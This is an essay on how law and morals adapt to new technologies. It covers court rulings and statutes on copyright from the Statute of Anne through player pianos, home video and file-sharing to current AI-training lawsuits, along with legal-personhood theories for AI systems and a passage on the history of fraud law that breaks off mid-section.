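# How law and morals take in new technologies: copyright, fraud, cyberbullying and the question of rights for AI systems

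## How rules reach new technologies, and what is asked about AI

Scholars of law and technological change study inventions that make possible acts, objects or relationships not named in existing rules. Courts and legislatures then have to decide whether an old rule applies, whether it should, and whether they need a new one.

In *McBoyle v. United States*, the courts had to decide whether a law on stolen motor vehicles covered an aeroplane. William McBoyle was charged with sending a stolen Waco aeroplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, in October 1926. Prosecutors relied on the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which defined a motor vehicle as an automobile, a truck, a motorcycle "or any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The trial court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a fine of $2,000, and an appeal court upheld the judgment.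 The Supreme Court reversed it in 1931. Although an aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the word "vehicle" makes most people think of something that moves on land. Congress later added aircraft to the Act.

With AI systems, the gap in the rules concerns their status more than any particular act. They might never gain rights. If they do, those rights might develop case by case through court rulings, narrow rules and settled practice (the gradual route), or a legislature might enact them (the legislative route). Some American states have already passed nonpersonhood statutes, which forbid courts to treat AI systems as legal persons. A few researchers have tried to forecast when AI systems might gain rights.

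### Moral norms and legal norms

A moral norm is a shared belief about what people ought to do or value, and people who break it face blame or feel guilty. A legal norm is a rule that a court or another public body will enforce. Theft breaks both. Letting down a friend usually breaks only a moral norm, while overstaying a parking meter breaks a legal norm but hardly any moral one.

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology alters moral beliefs and habits, grouped under decisions, relationships and perception. They study social morality, meaning what people in a society believe and practise, and take no position on whether what is truly right ever changes.

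A technology can change decisions by adding an option. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped, which preserved organs for transplant. Doctors and ethicists then had to decide whether it was permissible to do this for the sake of donation, and their answer involved a new definition of death. A technology can also change the drawbacks of an existing option. Effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to under 5 per cent, on some estimates, and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened.

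Technology can change relationships by supplying new partners (a distant correspondent, perhaps a robot), changing what partners expect of each other, or shifting power between them. Constant internet access led people to expect prompt replies to work email. Online price comparison took power from American car dealers, who began to bargain more honestly, according to fieldwork by the sociologist Stephen Barley. How technology changes perception is harder to specify. Obstetric ultrasound gave parents and doctors an image of the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient, but viewers interpreted the image according to what they already believed.

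Danaher and Sætra do not rank these mechanisms, and they treat technology as one of several causes of moral change. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, which examines four historical episodes of radical moral change, also finds several mechanisms. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to the taxonomy, adds that technology changes morals partly through moral concepts. It gives the example of "brain death", whose moral implications developed together with the new medical machines. Legislators also need a concept of a new wrong in order to forbid it.

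Moral opinion can change before the law does. Many employees came to resent getting email at all hours, some added notes to their messages telling colleagues not to answer in the evening, and some countries have forbidden managers to send or expect such messages. The law can also change first, as when legislatures let companies own property and sue, largely because this encouraged enterprise. A rival theory holds that companies are real entities that deserve their legal status and may even be moral persons, but Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observes that it appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges.

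A wide gap between law and morals may do harm. In a 1978 paper on "fabricated" beings, including robots and cyborgs, Dennis Tuchler warned that refusing personhood to human-like beings could set the law against public moral intuition and lead to cynicism and disobedience. He also feared that extending rights to them might damage humanity's sense of its own worth, and he did not settle the matter. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, counts his paper among the earliest on the subject.

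### How a court extends an old rule

Common law is law that judges make by deciding cases, which bind or guide later ones. A statute is a written law that a legislature passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two ways of using an earlier case. A court follows a precedent when the new facts are the same in all relevant respects, and reasons by analogy when they are only similar in a relevant way.

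Whether an earlier ruling covers a new technology depends largely on how broadly the judge describes that ruling. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could be read as covering drinks, consumable goods, or any article that may injure people if its maker is careless. The broadest reading includes products that had not yet been invented. A later court can also narrow a ruling by pointing to a new fact, which lawyers call distinguishing, as long as the narrower version still supports the result in the earlier case.

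*Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) describes a 1955 case in which an English court had to decide when and where a contract was formed if it was accepted by telex, a machine that sent typed messages over a wire. A contract accepted by telephone was formed when and where the other side received the acceptance, but a different rule governed acceptance by post. Telex was instantaneous like the telephone and written like the post. The judges applied the telephone rule because they thought speed was the feature that mattered, but a good lawyer could have argued for the postal rule, and no lawyer could have been sure of the outcome before the decision.

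She also imagines a rule that anyone who drives a horse-drawn carriage into a pedestrian must pay damages, even if the driver was not careless. If judges had made the rule to protect pedestrians from fast, heavy traffic, they could extend it to cars for the same reason. A court probably could not do so if a legislature had written the rule, because a car is not a horse-drawn carriage. Judges do interpret statutory words broadly (they have read "vehicle" in older laws to include motor cars), but only within what the words can mean.

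Even common-law judges have limited freedom to make new rules. In 1996, two justices of Australia's High Court wrote that any new rule must derive, logically or by analogy, from principles the courts already accept, and that other changes are for the legislature to make. Judges must also wait until someone brings a dispute, and then they have to decide it, whereas a parliament may leave the question alone for decades.

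Courts have even less room to extend criminal law to new technologies. They read penal statutes strictly and resolve genuine doubt about the meaning in the defendant's favour. A related principle forbids punishment without a prior law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, bars conviction for an act that was not an offence when the person did it. These limits exist because a court normally applies its ruling to events that have already happened. The judges who treated telex like the telephone were settling a contract dispute, but if the Supreme Court had treated an aeroplane like a car, McBoyle would have gone to prison under a reading that nobody could have relied on in 1926. Holmes conceded that thieves are unlikely to study the statute first, but he thought the public was owed fair warning. He refused to widen the Act on a guess about what Congress would have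 written had it thought of aircraft.

So a judge can be the first to decide whether a new kind of harm should be compensated, but punishing it usually requires a new statute unless an existing offence plainly covers it.

### Four legal problems caused by new technology

Most inventions need no legal response. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder, and the electric can opener required no law reform. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that other inventions cause.

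Sometimes a new technology creates a need for new rules. No one needed a law for vehicles on fixed track before railways existed. Once railways were built, legislators had to deal with dangers to workers and to the towns along the line.

New technology can also make it unclear how old rules apply. When trains in Illinois injured animals, the courts had to decide whether a railway line was more like a public highway or private property. The state's Supreme Court called it a public thoroughfare and held that the company had no duty to fence it. A later case treated the line as more like private property, but the railway won again. Sometimes the category itself becomes unclear. "Mother" had a settled meaning until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child.

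A clear rule may also cover too much or too little. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep it quiet, would exclude a silent, harmless car but allow a noisy machine that hovered overhead. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, protected workers with a present impairment. Under the Supreme Court's reading, it probably did not protect a healthy worker whose genetic test showed a risk of future disease. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

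Finally, rules become obsolete. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. The presumption made sense when paternity was hard to establish. Courts were using blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, but the legislature did not allow them to rebut the presumption until 1980. Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, had already described how technology alters the facts that justify a rule, and had added that it can also alter the cost of breaking or enforcing one.

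A rule whose scope is uncertain can prove too narrow once a court settles it. Until 1931 it was unclear whether the Motor Vehicle Theft Act covered aircraft, and then a ruling established that it did not. Bennett Moses argues that such failures differ from ordinary bad drafting because the drafters could not have foreseen the invention. That argument fits this case poorly, since Holmes pointed out that aircraft were well known when Congress passed the Act, and some gaps that seem to result from new technology are simply oversights.

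People disagree about how much new law these problems justify. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law are already adequate, and that lawmakers tend to move from wonder to fear and then pass brittle statutes that favour established firms. The concern about brittle statutes has some basis. In 1995 the Australian state of Victoria regulated fertility treatment by defining it as a transfer into "the body of a woman", so, as Bennett Moses notes, the scheme would not cover an artificial womb at all. But a legislature can enact a complete scheme at once, including exceptions, which judges deciding single disputes cannot do. The case for relying on judges is also much weaker for crimes, because judges are not allowed to extend the criminal law.

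### Protection, right and personhood

A protection is a rule that forbids harming something, whether or not that thing holds any right. Statutes protect old buildings, for example, without giving them rights. A legal right is a claim that courts enforce on behalf of its holder. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties, usually many of them. Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies.

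Legal theorists disagree about what an entity needs to count as a legal person. Novelli and colleagues describe two positions. On the singularist view, a single right or duty is enough, or even the capacity to hold one. People who take this view often define a right as any interest the law protects, which makes a dog covered by an animal cruelty statute a legal person. The obvious objection is that hardly anyone, in or out of court, treats dogs that way. On the cluster view, a person is an entity with a large set of legal capacities, measured against those of an adult human. A company qualifies because it can make contracts, own property, sue and be liable for wrongs, although it cannot marry. Children also qualify, even though a guardian has to act for them.

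Chesterman argues that the law either recognises an entity as a person or does not, but that the rights and duties attached to that status can vary. Ecuador's constitution, for example, gives nature rights but no duties. Giving an AI system duties without rights would work badly, because a system ordered to pay damages would need the right to own property.

The choice of view affects when an AI system would count as a legal person. Suppose a legislature forbade people to mistreat a certain kind of AI system. On the singularist view, with rights understood as protected interests, that one rule would create a legal person, so AI systems could gain personhood almost unnoticed. On the cluster view, the rule would do little more than protect the systems. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to hesitate to grant AI systems personhood without a statute, unless the systems have first exercised rights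 and filled social roles over a long period. They present this as a forecast based on limited evidence.

Earlier technologies and earlier non-human claimants supply more evidence if the same questions are asked about each. The first is what the old rule was and in which of the four ways it failed. The second is who asked for change, because politicians mostly respond to organised groups, and a large public with little at stake individually can lose to a small group with a lot at stake. The third is what the courts did, and whether they acted before or after the legislature. The fourth is whether the statute created a wrong, a right or a status, and the fifth is whether it protected the new entity itself or the people with an interest in it. The last is whether the result lasted. For example, Victoria's 1995 scheme restricted fertility treatment to heterosexual couples, but within five years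 a court held that restriction inoperative because it conflicted with federal discrimination law.

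## Copyright: from the printing press to the piano roll and the file

The printing press has the longest record of the technologies that led to a new legal right. A printer who paid for a manuscript, set it in type and ran off several hundred copies could lose most of his sales to a rival who bought one copy and reprinted it. The law of theft did not cover this, because the first printer still had his books. Rulers first dealt with the problem by granting privileges, which gave a named printer the sole right to print a title or a kind of book for some years. Venice gave Johannes of Speyer a five-year privilege over all printing in the city in 1469, and English monarchs later issued patents for Bibles and law books.

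### The Stationers' Company and the Act of 1710

In England, the main regulator of printing was a guild, the Stationers' Company, which the Crown incorporated in 1557. A member who entered a title in its register could stop other members from printing it. Members called this right the "copy" and treated it as permanent. COVE's *The Statute of Anne* explains that under the Licensing Act of 1662 the guild had the exclusive power to print and the duty to censor. This let the government police the press through the guild and gave members a near monopoly. Authors could sell a manuscript to a member but could not hold the copy themselves.

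Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695, which ended both censorship before publication and the Company's legal means of stopping outsiders from reprinting its members' books. Several bills to replace the Act failed. In December 1709 a group of influential booksellers petitioned the House of Commons, complaining that unauthorised reprints were causing owners "utter Ruin" and discouraging writers. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710*, traces how Parliament changed the resulting bill. The bill originally described books as the "undoubted Property" of their authors, or of whoever had bought them from the authors, and put no time limit on the right. Parliament removed the phrase "undoubted Property", added a time limit, and changed the title from a bill for "securing" property to an Act for "vesting" copies in authors or purchasers.

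The Statute of Anne, passed on 5 April 1710, gave the author of a new book, or any bookseller, printer or other person who had acquired the copy, the sole right to print it for fourteen years from publication. If the author was still alive then, the right returned to the author for another fourteen years. Books already in print got a single term of twenty-one years. The right no longer depended on membership of the Stationers' Company. In return, publishers had to register titles, supply nine copies to libraries and answer complaints about excessive prices under a new procedure.

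The fourteen-year copyright term was not inevitable. One pamphleteer had suggested ten years, and John Locke had suggested fifty or seventy. Deazley thinks the House of Lords split the term in two on purpose, because a single longer term would have stayed with the bookseller.

Historians disagree about whom the Act was for. John Feather thinks it preserved the dominance of a few London firms, while Lyman Ray Patterson sees it as a trade regulation aimed against monopoly. Deazley rejects both views and sees a bargain in which Parliament offered a limited right in exchange for a supply of useful books. The amendments support him against Feather, since several cost the booksellers money. The Act was poorly drafted. One clause was supposed to help people whom the Company's clerk refused to register, but read literally it gave the remedy to the clerk. More seriously, the Act never defined the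 right. Its title referred to "vesting", but its second section still referred to property being "secured", so people could argue that the property had existed all along.

### Did authors already have the right?

The twenty-one-year term for older books ran out in 1731. The booksellers went back to Parliament with bills in 1735 and 1737, but neither became law. *Commentary on the Booksellers' Bill (1737)* (Deazley, 2008) traces the history of both bills. The booksellers had more success in court, where they argued instead that an author owned a work for ever at common law and that the Act had only added penalties for a few years.

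The Court of King's Bench accepted this in *Millar v Taylor* in 1769. Andrew Millar had bought the rights to James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*, and Robert Taylor reprinted it after the statutory term had ended. Lord Mansfield and two other judges found for Millar. Everyone agreed that nobody could print an author's private manuscript without consent. Mansfield justified this rule on the ground that it was just for authors to profit from their own labour and to decide when and in what form their work appeared. He thought the same reasons applied after publication, so he extended the rule to published works. His side could also point to a clause in the Act that left other existing claims to printing rights as they were.

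Justice Yates dissented. He argued that property needed an object that someone could possess and distinguish from other people's, and that an author who published a work had given its ideas to the public. Opponents of the perpetual right also relied on the wording of the Act, which granted rights for fixed terms "and no longer". The Stamp Act of 1711 also supports their case, since Parliament evidently thought it could take away the property it had granted. Deazley notes that under this tax law, the owner of a pamphlet who failed to pay the duty lost all property in it, and anyone could then print it.

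*Millar* stood for five years. Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller who sold cheap reprints, also published *The Seasons*. Thomas Becket and his partners, who had bought the rights from Millar's estate, obtained an injunction against him. Donaldson appealed to the House of Lords, which asked the common-law judges for advice. By the usual count, most of the eleven who answered thought authors had a common-law right that survived publication, but six of the eleven thought the Act had taken it away. Historians still dispute whether the clerk recorded that last vote correctly. In February 1774 the Lords lifted the injunction. They gave no joint reasons, so *Donaldson v Becket* can mean either that the right had never existed or that Parliament had ended it, and lawyers argued for decades about which. In 1840 a barrister published his *Historical Sketch of the Law of Copyright* to show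 that the right had existed and that only a misreading of the Act had destroyed it.

The established reading of these years is that a publisher's right became an author's right. *On the Origin of the Right to Copy* (Deazley, 2004) re-examines this reading. The lawsuits were between booksellers, and Thomson had been dead for more than twenty years when Mansfield ruled on what was just for authors.

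The US Supreme Court faced the same question in *Wheaton v Peters* in 1834. Henry Wheaton had published reports of the Court's decisions, and his successor, Richard Peters, reprinted them in a cheaper, condensed form. It was doubtful whether Wheaton had completed all the formalities of the copyright statute, so he also claimed a right at common law. His lawyers argued that the Constitution lets Congress promote learning by "securing" rights to authors and inventors, which implied that those rights already existed. The majority replied that the same word applied to inventors, who had never had a perpetual right at common law. It held that authors owned their unpublished manuscripts, but that any exclusive right after publication came from Congress. Two justices dissented, partly on Mansfield's ground that people deserve the fruits of their labour.

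In both countries, judges had found a right by reasoning from an accepted one, and higher courts then confined it to unpublished work. One practical reason for leaving published work to legislatures is that the right needs a time limit. A judge can decide that authors deserve protection, but has no common-law principle for choosing fourteen years rather than thirteen. Justice Holmes later remarked that nobody could endure such a right for more than a limited period, so that it "hardly can be conceived except as a product of statute".

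### Why a piano roll was not a copy

The American copyright statute did not clearly cover the new player piano. In this machine, a roll of perforated paper passed over a bar, and each hole let air through to sound a note. The US Supreme Court noted in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908) that Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 of these instruments in 1902 and made at least a million rolls that year.

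The White-Smith company held the copyright in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Apollo company sold piano rolls that played them and paid nothing. The copyright statute gave owners the sole liberty of printing, publishing and copying a musical composition. White-Smith argued that a composer owns the order of the notes, as a writer owns the order of the words, and Apollo's own witnesses admitted that roll-makers copied that order. White-Smith also argued that it did not matter that Congress did not know of piano rolls when it first protected music in 1831. Apollo replied that the legislature had created the right, so only the legislature could extend it, and courts could not do so by analogy.

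Justice Day, writing for the Court, agreed with Apollo. Copyright was wholly statutory under *Wheaton*, so the case turned on the meaning of "copy". The Act required owners to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and to print a notice on a visible part of each. It also fined infringers a dollar for every sheet found in their possession. Day inferred that Congress had in mind objects people could read, and he defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll-makers could not read a roll as a musician reads a score, so he concluded that a roll was part of a machine. The appeal court had taken the same view in *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co*, calling the perforations "mere adjuncts of a valve mechanism".

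The result also agreed with earlier rulings in America and England that rolls and phonograph cylinders were not copies. Congress had since amended the copyright law several times without changing this. A broader reading of the law would also have made music boxes, which had long been familiar, into infringements. Day conceded that the roll-makers might be using composers' work without paying, but he considered that a matter for Congress.

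This reasoning depended mostly on the definition, which was open to attack. *Music tells us of things we have not seen*, a study of the trial, describes how the player piano exposed a divide between music as people hear it and music as they see it on the page. Day chose the music on the page, which Holmes thought missed the point of the right. A composer invents an arrangement of sounds, Holmes wrote, so anything that mechanically reproduces that arrangement ought to count as a copy, and if the statute was too narrow, Congress ought to widen it. He still voted with the majority because the earlier decisions all went the same way. Holmes asked which feature of the new machine mattered, as the judges did in the telex case, but they were free to apply common-law principles and he did not feel able to impose his answer.

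About a year later, Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers control over mechanical reproduction of their music. But the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, had signed exclusive contracts with dozens of music publishers in case the law changed, and rival firms warned of a monopoly. Congress therefore limited composers' control with a compulsory licence, which no court could have devised. Once a composer had allowed one company to record a piece, any other company could do so without permission by paying two cents for each roll or record.

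The compulsory licence remains part of American law. The two-cent rate stayed in force until 1978, long after inflation had removed most of its value.

### The video recorder and the bargain of 1998

A court can also decide that a new use is lawful. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, which let people record television programmes at home. They wanted to hold Sony responsible for its customers' copying. The copyright statute did not cover the liability of sellers of copying equipment, so the Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law. Under this rule, a seller is not liable for customers' infringements if the product is capable of substantial non-infringing uses.

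The Court then had to decide whether home recording was itself an infringement. American law has an exception called fair use, which judges developed and Congress wrote into the statute in 1976. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Most owners recorded programmes to watch them once at a more convenient time. The studios had not proved that this was likely to harm them, and some broadcasters, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, had no objection. In 1984 the Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought that copying a whole programme merely to watch it was not the kind of productive use the exception was meant to encourage.

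In both *White-Smith* and *Sony*, the majority declined to extend copyright to a new technology without clearer instructions from Congress. Congress supplied them after *White-Smith*, but after *Sony* it never banned or taxed the home video recorder, which millions of voters owned by then. It did put a levy on digital audio recorders in 1992. Whether Congress acts depends on who would have to give something up, so a ruling that seems to invite legislation can settle a matter for good.

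The internet raised a similar question about whether companies are liable for storing or carrying what other people copy. In 1993 a federal court in Florida held the operator of an electronic bulletin board liable for photographs from *Playboy* that subscribers had uploaded, although he said he had not known about them. Two years later a court in California declined to hold an internet access provider directly liable for a user's postings. Companies could not tell which approach later courts would follow. Record labels, film studios, telephone companies and online services negotiated over a statute, and Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998.

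Under the notice-and-takedown rule, a copyright owner who finds an infringing file sends a notice to the company hosting it. The host avoids paying damages if it removes the file promptly, did not already know of the infringement, and had a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. The uploader can object, and the host must then restore the file within about two weeks unless the owner sues. Hosts do not have to search for infringements.

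Copyright owners could now have files removed without going to court, and hosts no longer had to fear ruinous damages for their users' conduct. Owners also obtained new bans on breaking digital locks and on removing copyright information from works. The public had little part in the negotiation, and uploaders who receive mistaken notices have to contest them. The bargain has held for more than 25 years. In 2020 the US Copyright Office concluded that it had tilted against copyright owners, but did not recommend replacing it.

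### A legal wrong that many people did not accept

The 1998 rule was written for infringing files stored on a company's server. Napster, launched in 1999, let users find songs on one another's computers and copy them directly. Courts shut down its original service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held that companies that encourage infringement are liable even if their software also has lawful uses. The users had also broken existing law by making and distributing unauthorised copies.

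Many people who downloaded music were unconcerned about copyright. Madden and Lenhart (2003), in *Music Downloading, File-sharing and Copyright*, reported the Pew Internet Project's telephone surveys of American adults from that spring. Among internet users who downloaded music, 67 per cent said they did not care whether it was under copyright, up from 61 per cent in 2000, and 27 per cent said they did. These figures are limited evidence of moral opinion, because Pew asked only people who were already downloading, and someone can be indifferent to a rule without thinking it unjust.

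In September 2003 the record industry began suing individual users, starting with 261 people. When Pew repeated its telephone survey at the end of that year, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music had fallen from 29 to 14 per cent. Part of the fall may have been due to reluctance to admit downloading to an interviewer.

In April 2009 Sweden introduced a law that made it easier for copyright owners to identify file-sharers. Svensson and Larsson (2012), in *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe*, surveyed about a thousand people aged fifteen to twenty-five three months before the law took effect, and again six months later. Respondents reported sharing files somewhat less often, but social norms, measured by how strongly respondents said the people around them disapproved, had not changed. This suggests that the fear of being caught had some effect on file-sharing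 and that the moral standing of the rule had very little. However, six months is a short time for morals to change, and the study covered only young people.

Unlike a thief, a downloader leaves the owner's copy where it was, as the rival printer did, and the loss is a sale that might never have happened. Legislatures created copyright to encourage the production of books and music, and it is harder to feel a personal duty to serve that purpose than to obey the rule against taking someone's bicycle.

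### Training AI on copyrighted works

AI developers copy very large numbers of books, articles and images to train models whose output usually does not reproduce them. The current lawsuits are about whether this copying infringes the rights of human authors and publishers. Two separate questions are whether an AI system can be an author and whether people should have copyright-style rights in their own faces and voices.

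American courts are deciding the matter mainly through fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025, on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it served a very different purpose from the originals. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), Alsup compared the process to a person reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new. But he did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. The company settled that claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before fees and costs, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

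Judge Vince Chhabria was more sceptical in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who had sued offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market with competing books. He suggested that such "market dilution" could defeat the defence if there were better evidence for it. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) adds that he expected such copying to be illegal in many cases and thought companies would generally have to pay. The judges disagree partly about which analogy to use. A person who learns from books usually owes their authors nothing, but that person cannot produce thousands of rival books in an afternoon.

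The first federal appellate ruling on fair use in AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on memos based on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, so its purpose was much the same, and it could have used the judicial opinions, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court also counted harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. That last point is somewhat circular, because developers need to buy such licences only if unlicensed training is unlawful. *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear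 the case on 2 December. The decision does not settle whether training chatbots is fair use, because the judges stressed that ROSS's tool returned existing passages and could not write new text.

In a larger case in New York, the *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Both sides have asked the judge to decide fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by early November. The publishers argue that the companies copied whole articles for the same purpose newspapers have, to deliver news to readers. They also say the companies' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalise, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*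 (2026). OpenAI responds that its training was transformative and that its expert found only 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports. Even if that count is right, it covers only what the chatbot produces and does not settle whether OpenAI was allowed to copy the articles for training. The federal government has sided with the developers.

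Other claimants have turned to the 1998 ban on removing copyright information. Programmers complained that an AI coding assistant reproduced their code without their names or licence terms. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, relying on the ordinary meaning of "remove". As Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) explains, a defendant removes information by taking it off an existing copy, not by generating new code without it. The reasoning resembles Day's in *White-Smith*, where a word in the statute was also too narrow to cover a new machine. On 4 December the Second Circuit revived two news publishers' claim that OpenAI had stripped such information from their articles before training, according to Weld's *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). That ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who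 is right.

EU law has included an exception for text and data mining since 2019, before chatbots became popular. It permits the copying of lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the owner opts out. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He thought the exception generally covers the training of language models. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* also reports his view that a chatbot's answer may infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. In New York, the publishers are arguing that copyright has never required owners to opt out.

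## Fraud and computer crime: from false weights to deceiving a machine

Copyright disputes were mostly claims between private parties, but a fraudster or a hacker may go to prison, so judges have much less room to extend old rules. For a long time, English courts left even ordinary lies about money to the civil law.

### When cheating was a private matter

Theft at common law meant taking property against the owner's will. A swindler who persuaded the owner to hand it over usually committed no crime, according to *Cheats Punishable at Common Law* (2013). In *R v Jones* (about 1703), a man collected money by falsely claiming that someone else had sent him for it. Chief Justice Holt asked, "Shall we indict one for making a fool of another?" and told the victim to bring a civil action.

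Judges punished cheats who threatened the public at large, such as traders with false weights and gamblers with loaded dice. The cheat had to have used a lasting deceptive object, which lawyers called a false token, and not just a lie. A person of ordinary ability could not detect a false token but could make enquiries before believing a lie.

In 1761 this rule saved Thomas Wheatly, a brewer who had charged Richard Webb fifteen shillings for eighteen gallons of a beer called amber but delivered sixteen. After his conviction, his lawyers argued that he had only broken a contract and that Webb should have checked the quantity himself. The King's Bench report of *R v Wheatly* lists the earlier cases they relied on. In one, a seller had delivered coal a peck short of two bushels. In another, a borrower had obtained £600 by promising to send fine cloth and gold dust as security, then sent coarse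 cloth and no gold dust. The prosecution replied that a brewer who cheats in his trade cheats the public, and that the trial might have included proof of a false measure, although the indictment did not mention one.

In *Rex v Wheatly*, Lord Mansfield held that a cheat was punishable only if it affected the public, as when a man uses false weights "in the general course of his dealing". Wheatly, a brewer who had delivered short, went free, but he would have been guilty if he had poured the same sixteen gallons from a false measure. This was a poor test of public harm, because a brewer who regularly delivered short could cheat as many customers as one who used a false measure.

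### False pretences, the post and the wire

Parliament had already begun to make more kinds of cheating a crime. According to the American case report *People v. Hale*, a statute of Henry VIII made it a crime to cheat an individual with a false token, but apparently did not cover spoken lies. The *Obtaining Money by False Pretences, etc. Act 1757* removed the need for a token and applied to anyone who knowingly obtained money or goods by a false pretence, with intent to cheat. Its preamble described "evil-disposed Persons" who injured industrious families and damaged trade and credit. Courts could fine and imprison offenders, put them in the pillory, have them whipped in public or transport them to America for seven years.

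The Act was four years old when Wheatly's case came up, but the indictment charged him at common law and did not mention it. Prosecutors later made more use of the Act, and in 1789 the King's Bench upheld the convictions under it of men who had taken money for a share in a bet they had invented. The lie still had to concern a past or present fact, and the swindler had to obtain money or goods. Tricking someone into signing a bill of exchange did not clearly count until 1858, when Parliament passed *An Act to amend the Law of False Pretences*.

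The post let swindlers reach thousands of strangers who could not inspect the goods or the seller. The American federal government has no general power to punish fraud, but it runs the post, so in 1872 Congress made it a crime to use the mail for "any scheme or artifice to defraud". The bill's sponsor wanted to protect country people from "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions generally" in the large cities. In one trick he described, the swindler offered counterfeit banknotes by post, took the buyer's money and sent nothing.

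The US Supreme Court's *Durland v. United States* settled in 1896 how broadly these words applied. John Durland was president of the Provident Bond and Investment Company, which sold bonds for $10 down and $5 a month. His circular, headed "A Nut for Lottery Cranks to Crack", included a table of what the company would pay to redeem a bond. After six months, a holder who had paid in $40 would receive $60. Prosecutors alleged that Durland never intended to pay. He replied that fraud required a lie about an existing fact, and that because his company existed and did issue the bonds, he had at most planned to break a contract. Wheatly's lawyers had won with much the same argument.

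Justice Brewer ruled against Durland, holding that a promise about the future could be a scheme to defraud if the defendant didn't intend to keep it. If Durland had honestly expected to pay the promised returns, no court could have convicted him, however unrealistic the plan.

Brewer's broad reading can be reconciled with the strict reading of penal statutes, because "any scheme or artifice to defraud" is a much wider phrase than the word "vehicle" in McBoyle's case, and most people would call Durland's plan a fraud. Brewer's appeal to the evil that Congress wanted to remedy is weaker, because it comes close to the guesswork that Holmes later refused to do.

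In 1909 Congress wrote Brewer's interpretation into the statute. Prosecutors later used the statute against corrupt officials, arguing that the officials had defrauded citizens of honest government. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *McNally v. United States* in 1987. A party chairman and a Kentucky official had arranged for a share of the commissions on the state's insurance to go to a company they controlled, but prosecutors had not been required to prove that the state lost any money. The Court limited the statute to protecting money and property and told Congress to speak more clearly if it wanted the law to cover more. The next year Congress added schemes to deprive people of "honest services". In 2010 the Court limited that phrase to bribes and kickbacks (Doyle, 2011, *Mail and Wire Fraud*).

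The 1872 mail fraud offence required use of the post, so it did not cover a swindler who used only the telephone or the radio. Congress created a separate offence of wire fraud in 1952, and the Congressional Research Service (2011) notes that it was always meant to mirror mail fraud. Prosecutors could later apply it to email and websites without another statute, because these also send information by wire. Defining the crime by its medium left a gap for eighty years, but Congress hardly had to change the definition of fraud itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* (2019) calls both statutes "exceptionally broad".

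### Can anyone deceive a machine?

The offence of false pretences depended on the victim believing the lie. In 1903 an English judge defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe that something false is true. A vending machine can't believe anything, but for a while this hardly mattered, because a person who used a worthless metal disc to get cigarettes from a machine had taken them without the owner's consent. The court treated that as ordinary theft in *R v Hands* (1887).

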